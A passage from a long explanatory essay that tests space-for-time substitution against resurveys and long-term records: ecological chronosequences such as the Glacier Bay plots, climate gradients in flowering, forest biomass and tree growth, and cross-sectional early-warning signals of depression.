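The standard account of how old fields change came from North Carolina, where Oosting compared fields abandoned one to three years earlier with pine stands 11 to 75 years old. Oosting concluded that weeds give way to a grass called broomsedge by the third year, that pines close over the field within 10 to 15 years, and that oak and hickory replace the pines after 70 or 80 years. Researchers tested a similar sequence using permanent plots begun in 1958 in ten New Jersey fields. The broomsedge stage did not appear, and some early weeds stayed for long periods or peaked several times. In prairie country, Collins and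 Adams found from 32 years of plot records that a field could become prairie without passing through four orderly stages.

The evidence from the cottonwood ridges and cattail ponds is more damaging to the method than the evidence from North Carolina, because the order inferred at those sites was wrong. In North Carolina, pine seedlings were often present within a year of abandonment and took over later because they grew more slowly than the weeds. That contradicts the textbook explanation, in which each group of plants prepares the ground for the next, but not the order a visitor would see. A forester who predicted pines on a weedy field in fifteen years could still be right.

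### A century at Glacier Bay

When George Vancouver's expedition sailed past in 1794, ice filled what is now Glacier Bay in Alaska. The ice then retreated quickly, and visitors mapped its edge so often that ecologists know roughly when each stretch of land was exposed. The ecologist William Cooper used these dates to infer a sequence. Mosses and a mat-forming plant called *Dryas* came first, then willows, alder thickets, Sitka spruce and finally hemlock. Alder adds nitrogen to the soil, and textbooks taught that spruce could not establish until alder had done this. The main evidence was soil measurements from sites of different ages, which relied on the same assumption as Cooper's sequence, that the older sites had once been like the younger ones.

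Chapin and colleagues tested the explanation by planting spruce seeds at several stages. The seeds did not germinate or survive significantly better among alders than on newly colonized ground, and overall the alders hindered the seedlings.

In *Causes and Ecosystem Consequences of Multiple Pathways of Primary Succession*, Fastie (1995) tested the sequence with tree rings from 850 trees at 10 sites. Spruces at the middle-aged sites had the narrow early rings of trees that grew up under alder, but spruces at the three oldest sites, which the ice had left before 1840, lacked them. Those three forests had never passed through an alder thicket, although the textbook sequence treated them as its final stage.

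The likely reason is the distance to surviving spruce forest, which was much shorter for the three oldest sites when the ice left them. Fastie, in *Two centuries of primary succession at Glacier Bay, Alaska*, found that this distance explained up to 58 percent of the variation among sites in how much spruce arrived early, and that differences in ground material could not explain the contrast between old and young sites. The tree rings leave little doubt that the sites had different histories, but the cause is less certain because the sites nearest the spruce were also the first to lose their ice, so anything else that changed around 1840 could have contributed.

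Cooper also left a way to check the sequence directly. In 1916 he marked out one-square-meter plots on ground that had been ice-free for 17 to 37 years, expecting a plot's age to determine how it developed. His student Donald Lawrence kept visiting them until the 1980s, but after Lawrence died nobody knew exactly where they were. In *A foundation of ecology rediscovered*, Buma, Bisbing and colleagues (2017) describe how they found eight of the plots in 2016 using old photographs, compass directions in Cooper's notebooks and a metal detector. A ninth had eroded away. According to University of Colorado Denver's *Ecologist revives world's longest running succession study* (2019), magnetic north had since moved about 12 degrees, and plants had completely hidden the boulder Cooper used as a landmark.

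| Plots | Year the ice left | Distance from land the ice had not covered (km) | Main canopy in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 6 | 1899 | 76 | Willow |
| 7 and 8 | 1892 | 45 | Alder |
| 1 and 3 | 1879 | 72 | Willow |
| 2 | 1879 | 72 | Sitka spruce |

According to the records, the spruce on plot 2 did not follow an alder stage there. Lawrence first noted spruce on the plot in 1972, the same year alder was first found rooted in any of the plots, and that alder was on plot 8. Yet a visitor who saw only plots 4, 7 and 2 would find willow on the youngest, alder on the next and spruce on the oldest, as in the textbooks.

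Which plants arrived early mattered more. Plot 2 was the only one without willow in 1916, and it is the only one with spruce today. In the other plots, the willows grew into a dense canopy, and the researchers found no spruce seedlings beneath it. Buma and colleagues suggest that an early, complete cover of *Dryas* kept willow out of plot 2. But *Dryas* had also completely covered plot 6 by 1935, and that plot is now under willow, so *Dryas* cover cannot be the whole explanation.

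The plots also help separate the effects of age and distance from seed sources, because the oldest plots are not the closest. Buma and colleagues report that location predicted which species grew in a plot better than age did. This comparison is somewhat biased against age. In 1916 the oldest plots were more than twice as old as the youngest, and plant cover increased with age. By 2016 they were only 17 percent older, so age could explain much less of the difference between plots. The comparison also rests on eight square meters of ground, with only two plots at the nearer location.

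Some features did follow a common path, including a measure of diversity called the effective number of species. If $p_i$ is the share of species $i$, this number is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Ten equally common species give a value of 10. If one of them makes up 90 percent of the plants and the other nine share the rest equally, the value falls to about 1.2. Across the plots, the value fell over the century even as rare species arrived and the total number of species rose. The formula does not depend on which species dominates, so willow, alder and spruce plots can follow the same curve. Soil nitrogen increased with age, but soil depth did not. Walker and colleagues expected soils to become more alike over time, but soil depth still varied more than twofold.

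Buma, Bisbing and colleagues (2019), in *100 yr of primary succession highlights stochasticity and competition driving community establishment*, extended the plots and filled a gap in the records between the 1940s and the late 1980s. Most species had arrived soon after the ice left, largely by chance, and the communities then stayed stable for more than fifty years. The researchers found no predictable order of species and no common timetable.

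A century may still be too short to rule out convergence. Buma told the University of Colorado Denver that the plots "could all end up looking the same in one thousand years". Walker and colleagues' case for still using Glacier Bay to study soil depends on this convergence. The lack of young spruce under the willows is a reason to doubt that convergence will happen, but it doesn't disprove it.

### Forests with their own paths and timetables

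Glacier Bay is unusual because retreating ice left some ground tens of kilometers from the nearest forest. Tropical farmland might suit the method better, because seeds and living stumps are often nearby. Norden, Angarita and colleagues (2015), in *Successional dynamics in Neotropical forests are as uncertain as they are predictable*, tested how regular regrowth is at seven sites in Central and South America, using repeated measurements of the number of stems, basal area and the number of species. The records varied in plot size and length. A presentation by Norden lists four large plots in Costa Rica with more than 25 years of data and 14 small plots in dry Mexican forest with little more than three.

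Forests within each site followed very different paths, even after Norden and colleagues allowed for past land use, environment and starting condition. Differences between plots explained far more of the variation than forest age did. The researchers then built models with a predictable part and a random part. For some forest attributes, the best model reproduced the full set of records only when the two parts were about equally large.

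How much this harms prediction depends on whether the differences last. Suppose forest plots gain an average of 1 unit of basal area a year. If each plot's gain varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 unit, good and bad years largely cancel, and the total gain after 25 years averages 25 units with a standard deviation of 5. If instead each plot grows at its own constant rate, and those rates have a standard deviation of 1 unit across plots, the total still averages 25 units but has a standard deviation of 25. A chronosequence with many plots could recover the average in both cases, but in the second it would be a poor guide to how any particular forest will grow. Plot differences were important in Norden and colleagues' data, which suggests that tropical regrowth is often closer to the second case.

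*Start, speed, and direction of secondary forest succession* (Matsuo, Hordijk and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of such differences by following 122 plots in Ghana, Mexico and Australia, most of them from when farmers abandoned the land. Each year for up to five years, the researchers measured every woody stem at least one centimeter thick. Plots nearly everywhere except the wet Australian sites developed in a similar direction, toward larger and more varied vegetation, but they started from different points and changed at different speeds. Short, unmechanized farming in Ghana and Mexico had left living stumps and saplings, which gave the forest a head start. In Australia, where most of the land had been in use for over fifty years, tall grasses and ferns often dominated and recovery was slower.

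Two fields abandoned in the same year can therefore be at different stages, even if both are changing in the same direction, so years since abandonment are a poor measure of progress. The shared direction is also weaker evidence of a shared history than it seems, because an abandoned field has few trees to lose and can hardly become simpler. A companion study, *Multidimensional Recovery of Young Secondary Forests in Human-Modified Tropical Landscapes*, found steady increases in structure and diversity over the first five years but little change in the kinds of trees present.

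Kreyling (2024), in *Space-for-time substitution misleads projections*, found that the averages can be wrong too, in the mountain conifer forests of southern British Columbia. The study's archive, *Data from* (2024), covers 48 plots of 100 square meters, surveyed in 2003 and again in 2023. Some were in primary forest, and the others included young clear-cuts and clear-cuts twenty years older. By 2023 the young clear-cuts were as old as the older ones had been in 2003, so the space-for-time prediction could be tested directly.

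In 2003 the older clear-cuts resembled old-growth forest no more closely than the younger ones did. Treating them as stages of one history would suggest that two decades of regrowth brought no recovery, but the resurvey showed that the plots had been moving back toward old growth. In the earlier notation, $p+c$ was positive, meaning that later clear-cuts were further along at a given age than earlier ones had been. Kreyling names changes in climate, available species and forest management as possible reasons, but two surveys are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

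The recovery was still slow. Several herbs and mosses of old forests were missing fifty years after logging, and Kreyling predicts that the plant community will need 100 to 200 years to recover. That prediction has its own weakness, since it extrapolates from changes seen in the first decades to a much longer period.

### How much one return visit can prove

Most tests that compare a chronosequence with real change rely on very few return visits, so an unusual year can distort the result. Suppose a plot gains one species every ten years, and its count fluctuates from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 species. Over twenty years the real gain is 2 species, but the difference between two surveys, one at the start and one at the end, has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2}\approx 2.1$. If the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, about one resurvey in six would show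 a false loss of species. With a survey every year and a fitted trend line, the chance of getting the direction wrong falls to about 3 percent.

Chytrý, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust vegetation resurveys?*, measured this problem in European grasslands. They collected records from permanent plots that researchers had surveyed many times, usually every year. From each record they took pairs of surveys, as if ecologists had visited only twice, and compared the change between them with the trend in the full record. A single resurvey reliably showed the long-term trend in *community turnover*, the replacement of some species by others, but less reliably showed the trend in the number of species.

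These results make Kreyling's finding more credible because that finding concerns which species are present, though forest floors may not behave like grasslands. They also support the earlier suggestion that year-to-year fluctuations made the predictions of species richness at Cedar Creek inaccurate. Such fluctuations can also make a prediction match a single resurvey by luck.

Measures of turnover have a different problem because they count mistakes as change. If a plot has the same 20 species in both surveys, and the botanist in each survey overlooks any given species with a probability of 10 percent, each will list about 18 species, but only about 16 will appear on both lists. About 18 percent of the nearly 20 species recorded at least once would then appear to have arrived or disappeared. Verheyen (2018) found that observer errors and errors in relocating plots were large enough to matter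 in forest resurveys, especially those with few plots. Cooper's iron rods reduce relocation errors by marking the original spot.

### Whether famous failures condemn the method

Johnson and Miyanishi concluded that chronosequences are not generally useful for studying how vegetation changes. Their four cases alone cannot support such a broad conclusion. They chose these cases because textbooks used them, so the failure of all four does not show how often chronosequences fail. Textbooks had also simplified the original studies. Cowles had described different paths for different sides of a dune, and Dachnowski, who drew the famous diagram of a pond filling in, had warned that layers of peat did not always match the rings of plants at the surface.

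Yet the cases do show how long a wrong sequence can remain accepted if nobody checks it. Johnson and Miyanishi quote a journal editor who objected that "All these chronosequences cannot be wrong," but they can be if they share a bias. If farmers in every district give up their worst land first, a hundred chronosequences will agree with one another, and in all of them the effects of poor soil will look like effects of age.

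Defenders of the method blame the way people used it. Hester, Mitchell and Hewison, in *What drives divergence from chronosequence-based predictions of birch forest succession?*, suggest that some failures came from too few sites, missing stages or differences in place that researchers took for differences in time. They checked their own chronosequence of birch spreading over Scottish heather moorland against 34 years of records. The number of species changed as predicted, and so did the decline of heather. Bilberry and wavy hair-grass lasted much longer than expected, probably because sheep stopped grazing there in winter around 1990. Common bent, another grass, followed the prediction at none of the sites.

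Choosing better sites in the 1980s would not have prevented that error. The older woods may well have developed as the chronosequence implied, under grazing that the younger ones no longer experienced. Even if a chronosequence accurately describes how its old sites developed, it can mispredict how its young ones will develop.

The defense also becomes circular if ecologists identify misuse only after a prediction fails. It needs criteria that they can apply beforehand, such as those of Walker and colleagues. Glacier Bay is a hard case for those criteria. It has few plant species, well-known dates and almost no human disturbance, all of which should make a sequence trustworthy, but Buma and colleagues point out that its dominant plants did not follow a single path.

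Resurveys have supported other sequences. *Succession in a Tropical Dry Forest* (Carrington, Ross and Subedi, 2026) reports a resurvey in the Florida Keys, where forest had regrown on abandoned farms and other cleared land. Researchers sampled 23 stands in 1993, aged from 14 years to more than a century, and sampled 19 of them again in 2013. Deciduous trees dominated the youngest stands, and evergreens were common in the oldest. Over the twenty years, the species mix within stands shifted in the direction this pattern implied, even though a severe hurricane had struck just before the first survey. However, the test was lenient because it checked only the average direction of change, not whether stands changed as much as predicted. The corresponding shift in the trees' physical traits narrowly missed statistical significance.

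Access to seeds may explain the successes and failures better than accurate dates or a short list of species, since Glacier Bay had both of those and substitution still failed there. The Florida stands were a mosaic of different ages in a strip 15 kilometers long, on a single kind of limestone, so most species could probably reach every stand. At Glacier Bay, the distance to the nearest spruce varied almost thirtyfold between sites, and the first arrivals then kept others out.

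Stable conditions also seem to matter. The Florida forest had been protected since 1982 and had no major hurricane between the surveys, whereas grazing changed in Scotland, climate and logging may have changed in British Columbia, and people disturbed the oldest ponds by Lake Michigan. But the Florida test was also easier to pass. It required only the right direction of change, while the textbook sequences predicted particular species in a particular order. With so few cases, part of the difference between success and failure may reflect how specific each prediction was.

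## Whether differences between places match changes within places

A botanist who wants to know how warming will affect a cool meadow can look at a warmer one. Unlike a chronosequence, this comparison does not require that the warm meadow was once like the cool one. If plants flower five days earlier for each degree of difference between the meadows, the botanist assumes they will do the same for each degree the cool meadow warms. Evidence that two places had different pasts, like the tree rings at Glacier Bay, does not refute this assumption. Testing it requires comparing two slopes, one measured across places and the other within a place as its conditions change.

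As in the typing example, the slopes can differ because warmer places may also differ from cooler ones in ways that do not change when one place warms. Suppose that flowering in any meadow comes 5 days earlier for each degree of warming, and that warmer meadows also have sandier soil, which brings flowering forward by another 2 days per degree. The slope across meadows is then −7 days per degree, which exaggerates the effect of warming because warming a meadow does not make its soil sandier. Now suppose the extra 2 days come from inherited traits that evolved in response to warmth. If a cool meadow warmed, its plants might evolve those traits after enough generations, and −7 would then be right in the long run.

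### Flowering dates in Europe

Two studies published in October 2026 compared such slopes on a large scale and came to nearly opposite conclusions. The one favorable to space-for-time substitution, *Phenological responses to temperature are similar across spatial and temporal gradients* (Silva-Cala, Rauschkolb and colleagues, 2026), used volunteers' records of when 23 species of herbs and dwarf shrubs began to flower at 7,341 European sites between 1950 and 2022. It related flowering date to temperature by fitting one line per year across sites and one line per site across years. Flowering came 7.08 days earlier per °C across sites and 8.95 days earlier within sites. For 2°C of warming, the differences between sites would predict an advance of about 14 days, and the changes within sites about 18.

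All 73 yearly slopes were negative, but 470 of the 7,205 slopes within sites (6.5 percent) were positive, meaning that flowering came later in warmer years. Silva-Cala and colleagues conclude that a gradient shows the general direction of the response but understates how much it varies from place to place. Late snowmelt or drought could explain some of the delays. Others may be due to chance, because a site's slope rests on only about 100 observations, compared with about 10,000 for a yearly slope, so the random error in a site's slope is roughly ten times as large.

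The agreement between the averages is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that gave each site its own average flowering date failed to converge, so Silva-Cala and colleagues made every line pass through a common date, about May 4, at the average temperature. Suppose a site is $d$ degrees warmer than average and flowers $m$ days later than the common date, while its temperature varies from year to year with variance $s^2$. If the true slope within the site is $b$, the line that fits best through the fixed point has the slope

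$$\frac{s^2b+d\,m}{s^2+d^2}.$$

A site that is 1°C warmer than average and flowers 10 days early, with $s^2=0.5$ and $b=-5$, has an estimated slope of −8.3 days per °C. This is much closer to the difference between sites (−10) than to the true change within the site (−5). The estimate of change within sites includes part of the difference between them, which tends to make the within-site and between-site estimates more similar.

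The problem is worse for single species, because one that flowers in August is about a hundred days later than the common date. Its slope then depends heavily on whether it grows in warmer or cooler places than average. The species results are accordingly erratic:

| Species | Across sites (days per °C) | Within sites (days per °C) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood anemone | −6.9 | −7.6 | 93% |
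| Heather | 5.7 | −2.5 | 87% |
| Winter aconite | −4.7 | −23.4 | 79% |
| Sweet violet | 5.1 | −1.5 | 57% |

The similarity score measures how much the two sets of slopes overlap, so it can be high when both sets are widely scattered. Heather scores 87 percent even though the averages of its two sets have opposite signs. Scores of at least 60 percent for 22 of the 23 species are therefore weak evidence that a gradient would predict their response to warming.

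Neither slope accounts for all of the change that the volunteers recorded. Among species observed throughout, the average flowering date was 26 days earlier in 1986–2022 than in 1950–1985, but the average temperature rose by 0.85°C, which would explain only six to eight days. Silva-Cala and colleagues infer that something besides temperature contributed. A change in which species or sites the volunteers covered could also have shifted the average, since the later period has only about half as many observations. Other data support the slopes' agreement in direction. In American herbarium specimens that Silva-Cala and colleagues cite, flowering responded to temperature in the same direction, and by a similar amount, across space and over time.

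### Forest biomass around the world

The unfavorable study, Yang and Anderegg's *Divergent Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities of Forest Biomass to Climate* (2026), used satellite estimates of the carbon in living trees from 2000 to 2019, on a grid of one-degree cells. It measured how biomass responds to climate across space by comparing neighboring cells in five-by-five blocks, and over time by comparing the 20 yearly values within each cell. Temperature and rainfall explained a median of 48 percent of the variation in biomass across space but only 22 percent over time.

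The slopes across space were typically about ten times as steep as those over time. For the middle 80 percent of cells, one extra degree was associated with a change of between −7.8 and +5.0 tonnes of carbon per hectare across space, and between −0.8 and +1.0 tonnes over time. The two sets of slopes were almost uncorrelated, with a coefficient below 0.15, so a cell with a strongly negative slope across space did not usually have one over time.

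Some of this gap comes from the data. Two variables unrelated to a set of 20 yearly readings will "explain" about 11 percent of their variation by chance alone, so 22 percent is a weak result. Yang and Anderegg acknowledge that the figure for space is probably too high, because neighboring forests share soils and past disturbances as well as climates. Satellites also measure differences between regions better than small changes from one year to the next. Yang and Anderegg argue that such errors would not systematically reverse the sign of a slope. That is true on average, but noise can easily produce the wrong sign in a cell whose real slope is near zero, and it lowers the correlation between the two sets of slopes. If real differences made up a fifth of the variance in the slopes over time and three fifths across space, even perfect agreement would appear as a correlation of only 0.35, and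 the observed correlation is well below that.

A tenfold difference in steepness is less damaging than it sounds, because biomass builds up over decades. One hot summer can stunt a year's growth but barely changes the total amount of wood. In a yearly version of the earlier model of slowly adjusting vegetation, a forest closes a fraction $k$ of the gap between its biomass and the level that suits the year's temperature:

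$$y_t=(1-k)\,y_{t-1}+k\beta x_t.$$

If temperatures vary independently from year to year, the slope of biomass on the same year's temperature is $k\beta$. With $k=0.1$, that is one tenth of the long-run slope $\beta$, even though a spatial gradient with slope $\beta$ predicts the forest's eventual state perfectly. Plants that flower every spring have a $k$ much closer to 1, which may explain much of the contrast between the two studies. But slow adjustment can only shrink a slope, so it can't explain why the slopes of many forests had opposite signs.

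Forecasts depend heavily on which slope is used. When Yang and Anderegg applied the slopes to climate projections up to 2100, those over time mostly implied slight gains in forest carbon worldwide, while those across space often implied losses, especially in tropical South America and central Africa. Both kinds of slope implied a loss in the Amazon. Computer models that directly simulate forests projected gains of more than 100 billion tonnes of carbon under high emissions, probably in part because extra carbon dioxide makes trees grow faster in these models.

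### Warm places and warm years

Tree rings allow a stricter test because they record growth in every year of a tree's life. Perret, Evans and Sax (2023), in *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response*, collected 339 growth records by coring ponderosa pines in 23 populations across the western United States. The trees grew faster in warmer places but more slowly in warmer years. They grew faster both in wetter places and in wetter years. Differences between places can therefore be a fair guide to how trees respond to changes in one climate variable but mislead about how the same trees respond to another.

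Perret and colleagues then checked which slope predicted better. They fitted their model to growth between 1900 and 1982, when the region's climate was fairly stable, and predicted growth from 1982 to 2015, when it was warming. The differences between places implied that the trees would grow faster, but they grew more slowly, as the responses to warm years had implied. At sites that had warmed by more than about half a degree, the predictions from the gradient were negatively correlated with what happened. Under very high emissions, the gradient implies growth increases of up to 300 percent by 2100, while the responses to warm years imply declines in most populations.

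The same reversal appears in a much larger dataset. Klesse, DeRose and colleagues (2020), in *Continental-scale tree-ring-based projection of Douglas-fir growth*, analyzed 2.7 million rings in 30,388 records from 2,699 sites from Canada to Mexico. Douglas firs in warmer places had wider rings on average, but in most places and seasons unusual warmth made the rings narrower, probably because heat dries out the trees. Populations in warm places may have adapted genetically over thousands of years, which a single tree can't do during a hot summer.

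Klesse and colleagues still used part of the gradient. They separated a tree's average growth from its sensitivity, meaning how strongly its growth reacts to an unusual year. Suppose that trees at a cool site grow 2.0 mm a year and lose 0.05 mm of growth for each extra degree, while trees at a site 2°C warmer grow 3.0 mm and lose 0.15 mm. If the cool site warms by 2°C, full substitution predicts that its trees will grow 3.0 mm, like those at the warm site. Keeping the cool site's own average and sensitivity gives 1.9 mm. Klesse and colleagues' method keeps the cool site's average but uses the warm site's sensitivity, which gives 1.7 mm.

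Some evidence supports splitting the gradient in this way. When foresters plant trees from different regions side by side, the trees often grow at different rates but react similarly to good and bad years. This suggests that average growth depends more on inheritance, which changes slowly, and sensitivity more on present conditions. But Klesse and colleagues know of no study that has measured the two contributions. With their method, the median projected growth for 2011–2040 was 13 percent below the twentieth-century average, and northwestern Mexico had the largest decline, at 30 percent. Their model predicted year-to-year growth well in most regions when they fitted it to one half of the record and tested it on the other. That supports the estimated sensitivities but doesn't directly test whether a cool site's trees become as sensitive as a warm site's when the climate changes.

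### Quick responses and slow adjustment

The pine test covered 33 years, but ponderosa pines live for 100 to 1,000. Most of the processes that might make a cool forest resemble a warm one, such as the spread of better-suited genes or the arrival of other species, had hardly begun. *Scientists may be using a flawed strategy to predict* (2023), a University of Arizona news release, quotes Evans, one of the researchers, as saying that spatial patterns "reflect an end point after a long period of time". The gradient failed over three decades but could still be right about that end point, so the test does not show that a place's own record is always the better guide.

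A simple formula combines the two kinds of response. Let $b$ be the immediate effect of one extra degree and $\beta$ the eventual effect, which a gradient shows if the places on it have fully adjusted to their climates. If the slow adjustment has a time scale of $\tau$ years, the effect $t$ years after a sudden and permanent warming of one degree is

$$\Delta y(t)=e^{-t/\tau}\,b+\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)\beta.$$

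Suppose $b=-2$, $\beta=3$ and $\tau=100$. After ten years the effect is −1.5, so a forecast from past warm years is roughly right and one from the gradient has the wrong sign. After 51 years the effect is zero, and both forecasts are badly wrong. After 300 years the effect is 2.8, and the forecast from the gradient is roughly right.

In *Matching the forecast horizon with the relevant spatial and temporal processes*, Adler, White and Cortez found the same pattern in two computer simulations. In one, they warmed a cold site where most plants carried genes suited to the cold. The population crashed, as expected from its past responses to warm years, and then recovered as genes suited to warmth became common, which could not be predicted from the past record. In the other, a plant species at first gained from warming but later fell below its original abundance as faster-growing competitors moved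 in. Forecasts from the site's own record were best for about 250 years after warming began, and forecasts from the gradient were best after about 1,500 years.

A weighted average of the two forecasts fitted well throughout, with the weight shifting from the site's record to the gradient. Adler and colleagues point out that they could set those weights only because they already knew the outcome. Nobody has a reliable way to choose them in advance, and intuition can be wrong. Faster seed dispersal sped up the transition, as expected, but giving plants a wider temperature tolerance slowed it, probably because natural selection was then weaker. The simulations also made the gradient's forecast more likely to be right eventually, because every site began in balance with its climate and the new climate eventually stopped changing. A real forest may never come into balance with a climate that keeps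 changing.

Forests in 2100 are hard to forecast because that date probably falls between the two regimes. Yang and Anderegg suggest that gradients should in theory work better over decades to centuries, but say this is hard to test. Their opposing forecasts for 2100 could both be wrong, and the truth need not lie halfway between them. Perret and colleagues doubt that evolution or migration will save the pines by then, because trees reproduce slowly and their spread already lags behind climate change. They also warn that their forecast may be too optimistic, because it assumes that each further degree of warming does the same harm, whereas trees may suffer more once temperatures go beyond anything in their past.

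### When a gradient is more likely to work

Lovell, Collins and colleagues review this method in *Space-for-time substitutions in climate change ecology and evolution* and conclude that its record is mixed and that most users have never tested its main assumption. They divide the risks into two groups. The climate variable may not be the cause of the differences between places, or it may be the cause but have a different effect over time than it has across places.

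Researchers can reduce the first risk by using several gradients. Temperature falls with altitude, falls toward the poles and rises toward city centers, but day length changes only with latitude, and pollution is mainly a problem in cities. If the response to temperature has a similar slope along all three gradients, some other cause is less likely to explain it. Moving plants from different sites to a shared garden shows which differences persist under the same conditions and which disappear at once because they were direct reactions to the environment. Direct reactions should appear quickly at a warming site, while inherited differences will take generations to develop there, if they develop at all.

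Such experiments can also show whether the organisms in each place have caught up with its present climate, as researchers who use a gradient have to assume. Lovell and colleagues describe one in which researchers grew thale cress from across Europe in gardens in four countries. Local plants did best in three of the gardens, but in Finland plants from a historically warmer place did better than the local ones. This suggests that the Finnish plants had fallen behind a warming climate, though with only four gardens something other than temperature could be the cause. A study of European birds and butterflies found a similar lag over 18 years, during which temperatures shifted north by 249 km but the mix of species shifted by only 37 km for birds and 114 km for butterflies.

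If every place lags by the same amount, the lag shifts them all equally and leaves the slope of the gradient unchanged. Errors arise when some places lag further behind than others, or when the lag grows because warming speeds up.

Predictions are also safer when the future conditions already exist somewhere on the gradient. No current site shows what will happen as the hottest one warms, and a place may face a combination of heat and rainfall that occurs nowhere today. Lovell and colleagues therefore want researchers to check a gradient twice, first against other places and then against change over time, using old surveys, museum specimens, tree rings or fossils. Most have done only the first check, which cannot show whether a pattern across places also holds as one place changes. Short-term forecasts are a quicker way to do the second, but success over a few years can make the distant future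 look more predictable than it is, because only the fast responses have had time to appear.

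## Whether warning statistics compared across people foretell change in one person

Researchers can also use a cross-section to rank units by how slowly they recover, as a sign of how close each is to a sudden change. Depression research provides the fullest direct test of such rankings, because people can record their moods dozens of times in a week and later report whether they became depressed.

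### People whose low moods linger

Van de Leemput and colleagues (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination of depression*, studied people from the general population and patients with depression, who rated their feelings many times a day for several days. The researchers compared people's autocorrelations, which measure how long moods linger. In the general population, people with higher autocorrelations in feelings such as sadness and anxiety later reported more severe depressive symptoms. The researchers took this as evidence that a person's moods recover more slowly as that person approaches a tipping point.

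Bos and De Jonge objected that the study had not separated variation between people from variation within them. The original researchers replied that comparisons between people provided first empirical support for critical slowing down. They had a point, because if people's moods begin to linger before a depression, those about to become depressed should have somewhat higher autocorrelations on average than everyone else. But the same difference would appear if people whose moods had always lingered had also always been more prone to depression.

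Even if everyone did slow down before becoming depressed, comparing people would reveal little about any one of them. Suppose that people's usual autocorrelations have a standard deviation of 0.15, and that each person's autocorrelation rises by 0.1 before they become depressed. A randomly chosen person about to become depressed would then have a higher autocorrelation than a randomly chosen stable person 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Estimating each autocorrelation from 45 ratings adds enough error to reduce this to about 64 percent.

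### Young people followed for a year

Schreuder, Hartman and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning signals in psychopathology*, repeated the test with twins from the Belgian general population, with an average age of 18. The participants rated their feelings on a seven-point scale ten times a day for six days, completing about 45 of the 60 questionnaires on average. They also filled in a 90-item symptom checklist before the six days and again a year later. The researchers analyzed the people whose symptoms had increased, including 180 with an increase in depressive symptoms.

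In simplified form, their model predicts person $i$'s mood $m$ at one rating from the mood at the rating before:

$$m_{it}=a_i+dP_i+(b_i+cP_i)(m_{i,t-1}-\bar m_i)+e_{it}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the increase in symptoms over the year, $\bar m_i$ is the person's average mood, and $b_i+cP_i$ is the autocorrelation. If people whose moods linger tend to get worse, $c$ is positive.

For depression, the standardized estimate of $c$ was 0.02 for feeling down and 0.01 for feeling listless, and neither differed significantly from zero. Increases in anxiety and physical complaints were also unrelated to autocorrelation after correction for multiple tests. The exception was interpersonal sensitivity, a scale that covers suspicion and feeling inadequate around others. People whose suspicious feelings lingered had larger increases on it (estimate 0.12, standard error 0.03).

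A result four times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance, even among 28 combinations of feelings and symptoms. However, the average suspicion rating was only 1.39 out of 7, so most people reported almost none most of the time, and a person's autocorrelation could depend on a few hours of stronger suspicion.

The negative result for depression is not decisive either. Critical slowing down is supposed to precede large shifts, but only 31 percent of the depression group got worse by enough to count as a reliable change. The researchers also left out everyone who improved or stayed the same, so they could test only whether autocorrelation was higher in people who got much worse than in those who got slightly worse, not whether it separates people who will get worse from people who won't.

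Schreuder and colleagues found their strongest evidence against the 2014 claim by running both studies' analyses on both datasets. The 2014 analysis linked autocorrelation to later severity in both datasets, while the new one found no link between autocorrelation and increases in depression in either. They attribute the disagreement to how the 2014 analysis handled symptoms people already had at the start. It included initial severity as a separate term, which adjusted the predicted mood, but later severity still included any symptoms that had persisted.

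Initial and later severity correlated at 0.68 in the 2014 data. If autocorrelation correlated at 0.3 with initial severity and had no other connection to later severity, it would still correlate with later severity at $0.3\times0.68\approx0.20$, because people who are unwell now tend to be unwell later. Autocorrelation was related to current severity in both datasets, so the 2014 study probably detected existing symptoms rather than an approaching change.

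Simpler measures can also detect existing symptoms. People's average level of negative mood was associated with the current severity of their symptoms. In a meta-analysis that Schreuder and colleagues cite, the weak link between lingering moods and depressive symptoms disappeared once researchers controlled for how intense people's moods were.

Schreuder and colleagues suggest that depression and interpersonal sensitivity gave different results because they develop at different speeds. Depression may develop quickly, with signals only in the last few weeks before it worsens, while interpersonal sensitivity may develop slowly enough for signals to appear a year ahead. They proposed this after seeing the results, and they had no measurements from the weeks just before anyone got worse. Studies that monitor people through those weeks can test the idea.

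### What two waves of a survey can reveal

The studies of van de Leemput and Schreuder at least had dozens of ratings from each person. An analyst who has only two waves of a survey might be tempted to correlate everyone's score in the first wave with their score in the second and treat the result as an autocorrelation. An invented example shows why this fails. Let person $i$'s score be a stable personal average plus a fluctuation that partly carries over:

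$$y_{it}=\mu_i+x_{it},\qquad x_{i,t+1}=\alpha x_{it}+\epsilon_{i,t+1}.$$

Suppose that people's averages have variance $\sigma_\mu^2=4$, that the random disturbances have variance 1 and that $\alpha=0.5$. The variance within each person is then

$$V_W=\frac{1}{1-\alpha^2}=1.33,$$

and the variance across people at one moment is $4+1.33=5.33$. The correlation between the two waves is

$$\rho_{12}=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2+\alpha V_W}{\sigma_\mu^2+V_W}=\frac{4+0.67}{5.33}=0.875.$$

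This is far above 0.5, because people with high averages score high in both waves. If everyone's autocorrelation now rises to 0.9, $V_W$ quadruples to 5.26. Yet the correlation between waves only rises to 0.94. If the change affects one person in ten, it barely moves at all:

| | $\alpha=0.5$ in everyone | $\alpha=0.9$ in one person in ten | $\alpha=0.9$ in everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance across people | 5.33 | 5.73 | 9.26 |
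| Correlation between waves | 0.875 | 0.886 | 0.943 |

With 1,000 people, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.007, so an analyst comparing the first two columns could easily miss the difference. A high correlation also doesn't prove slowing. If people's averages had a variance of 10.4 instead of 4, the correlation would be 0.943 even with $\alpha=0.5$ in everyone.

The formula also implies that a cross-section would work perfectly if everyone had the same average, because $\sigma_\mu^2$ would then be zero and $\rho_{12}$ would equal $\alpha$. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, point out that, in theory, one would measure the rise in autocorrelation or variance across replicates, meaning many runs of the same system. But people are not replicates, because they differ in their usual moods and in how far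 they are from a tipping point.

### Monitoring one person until something happens

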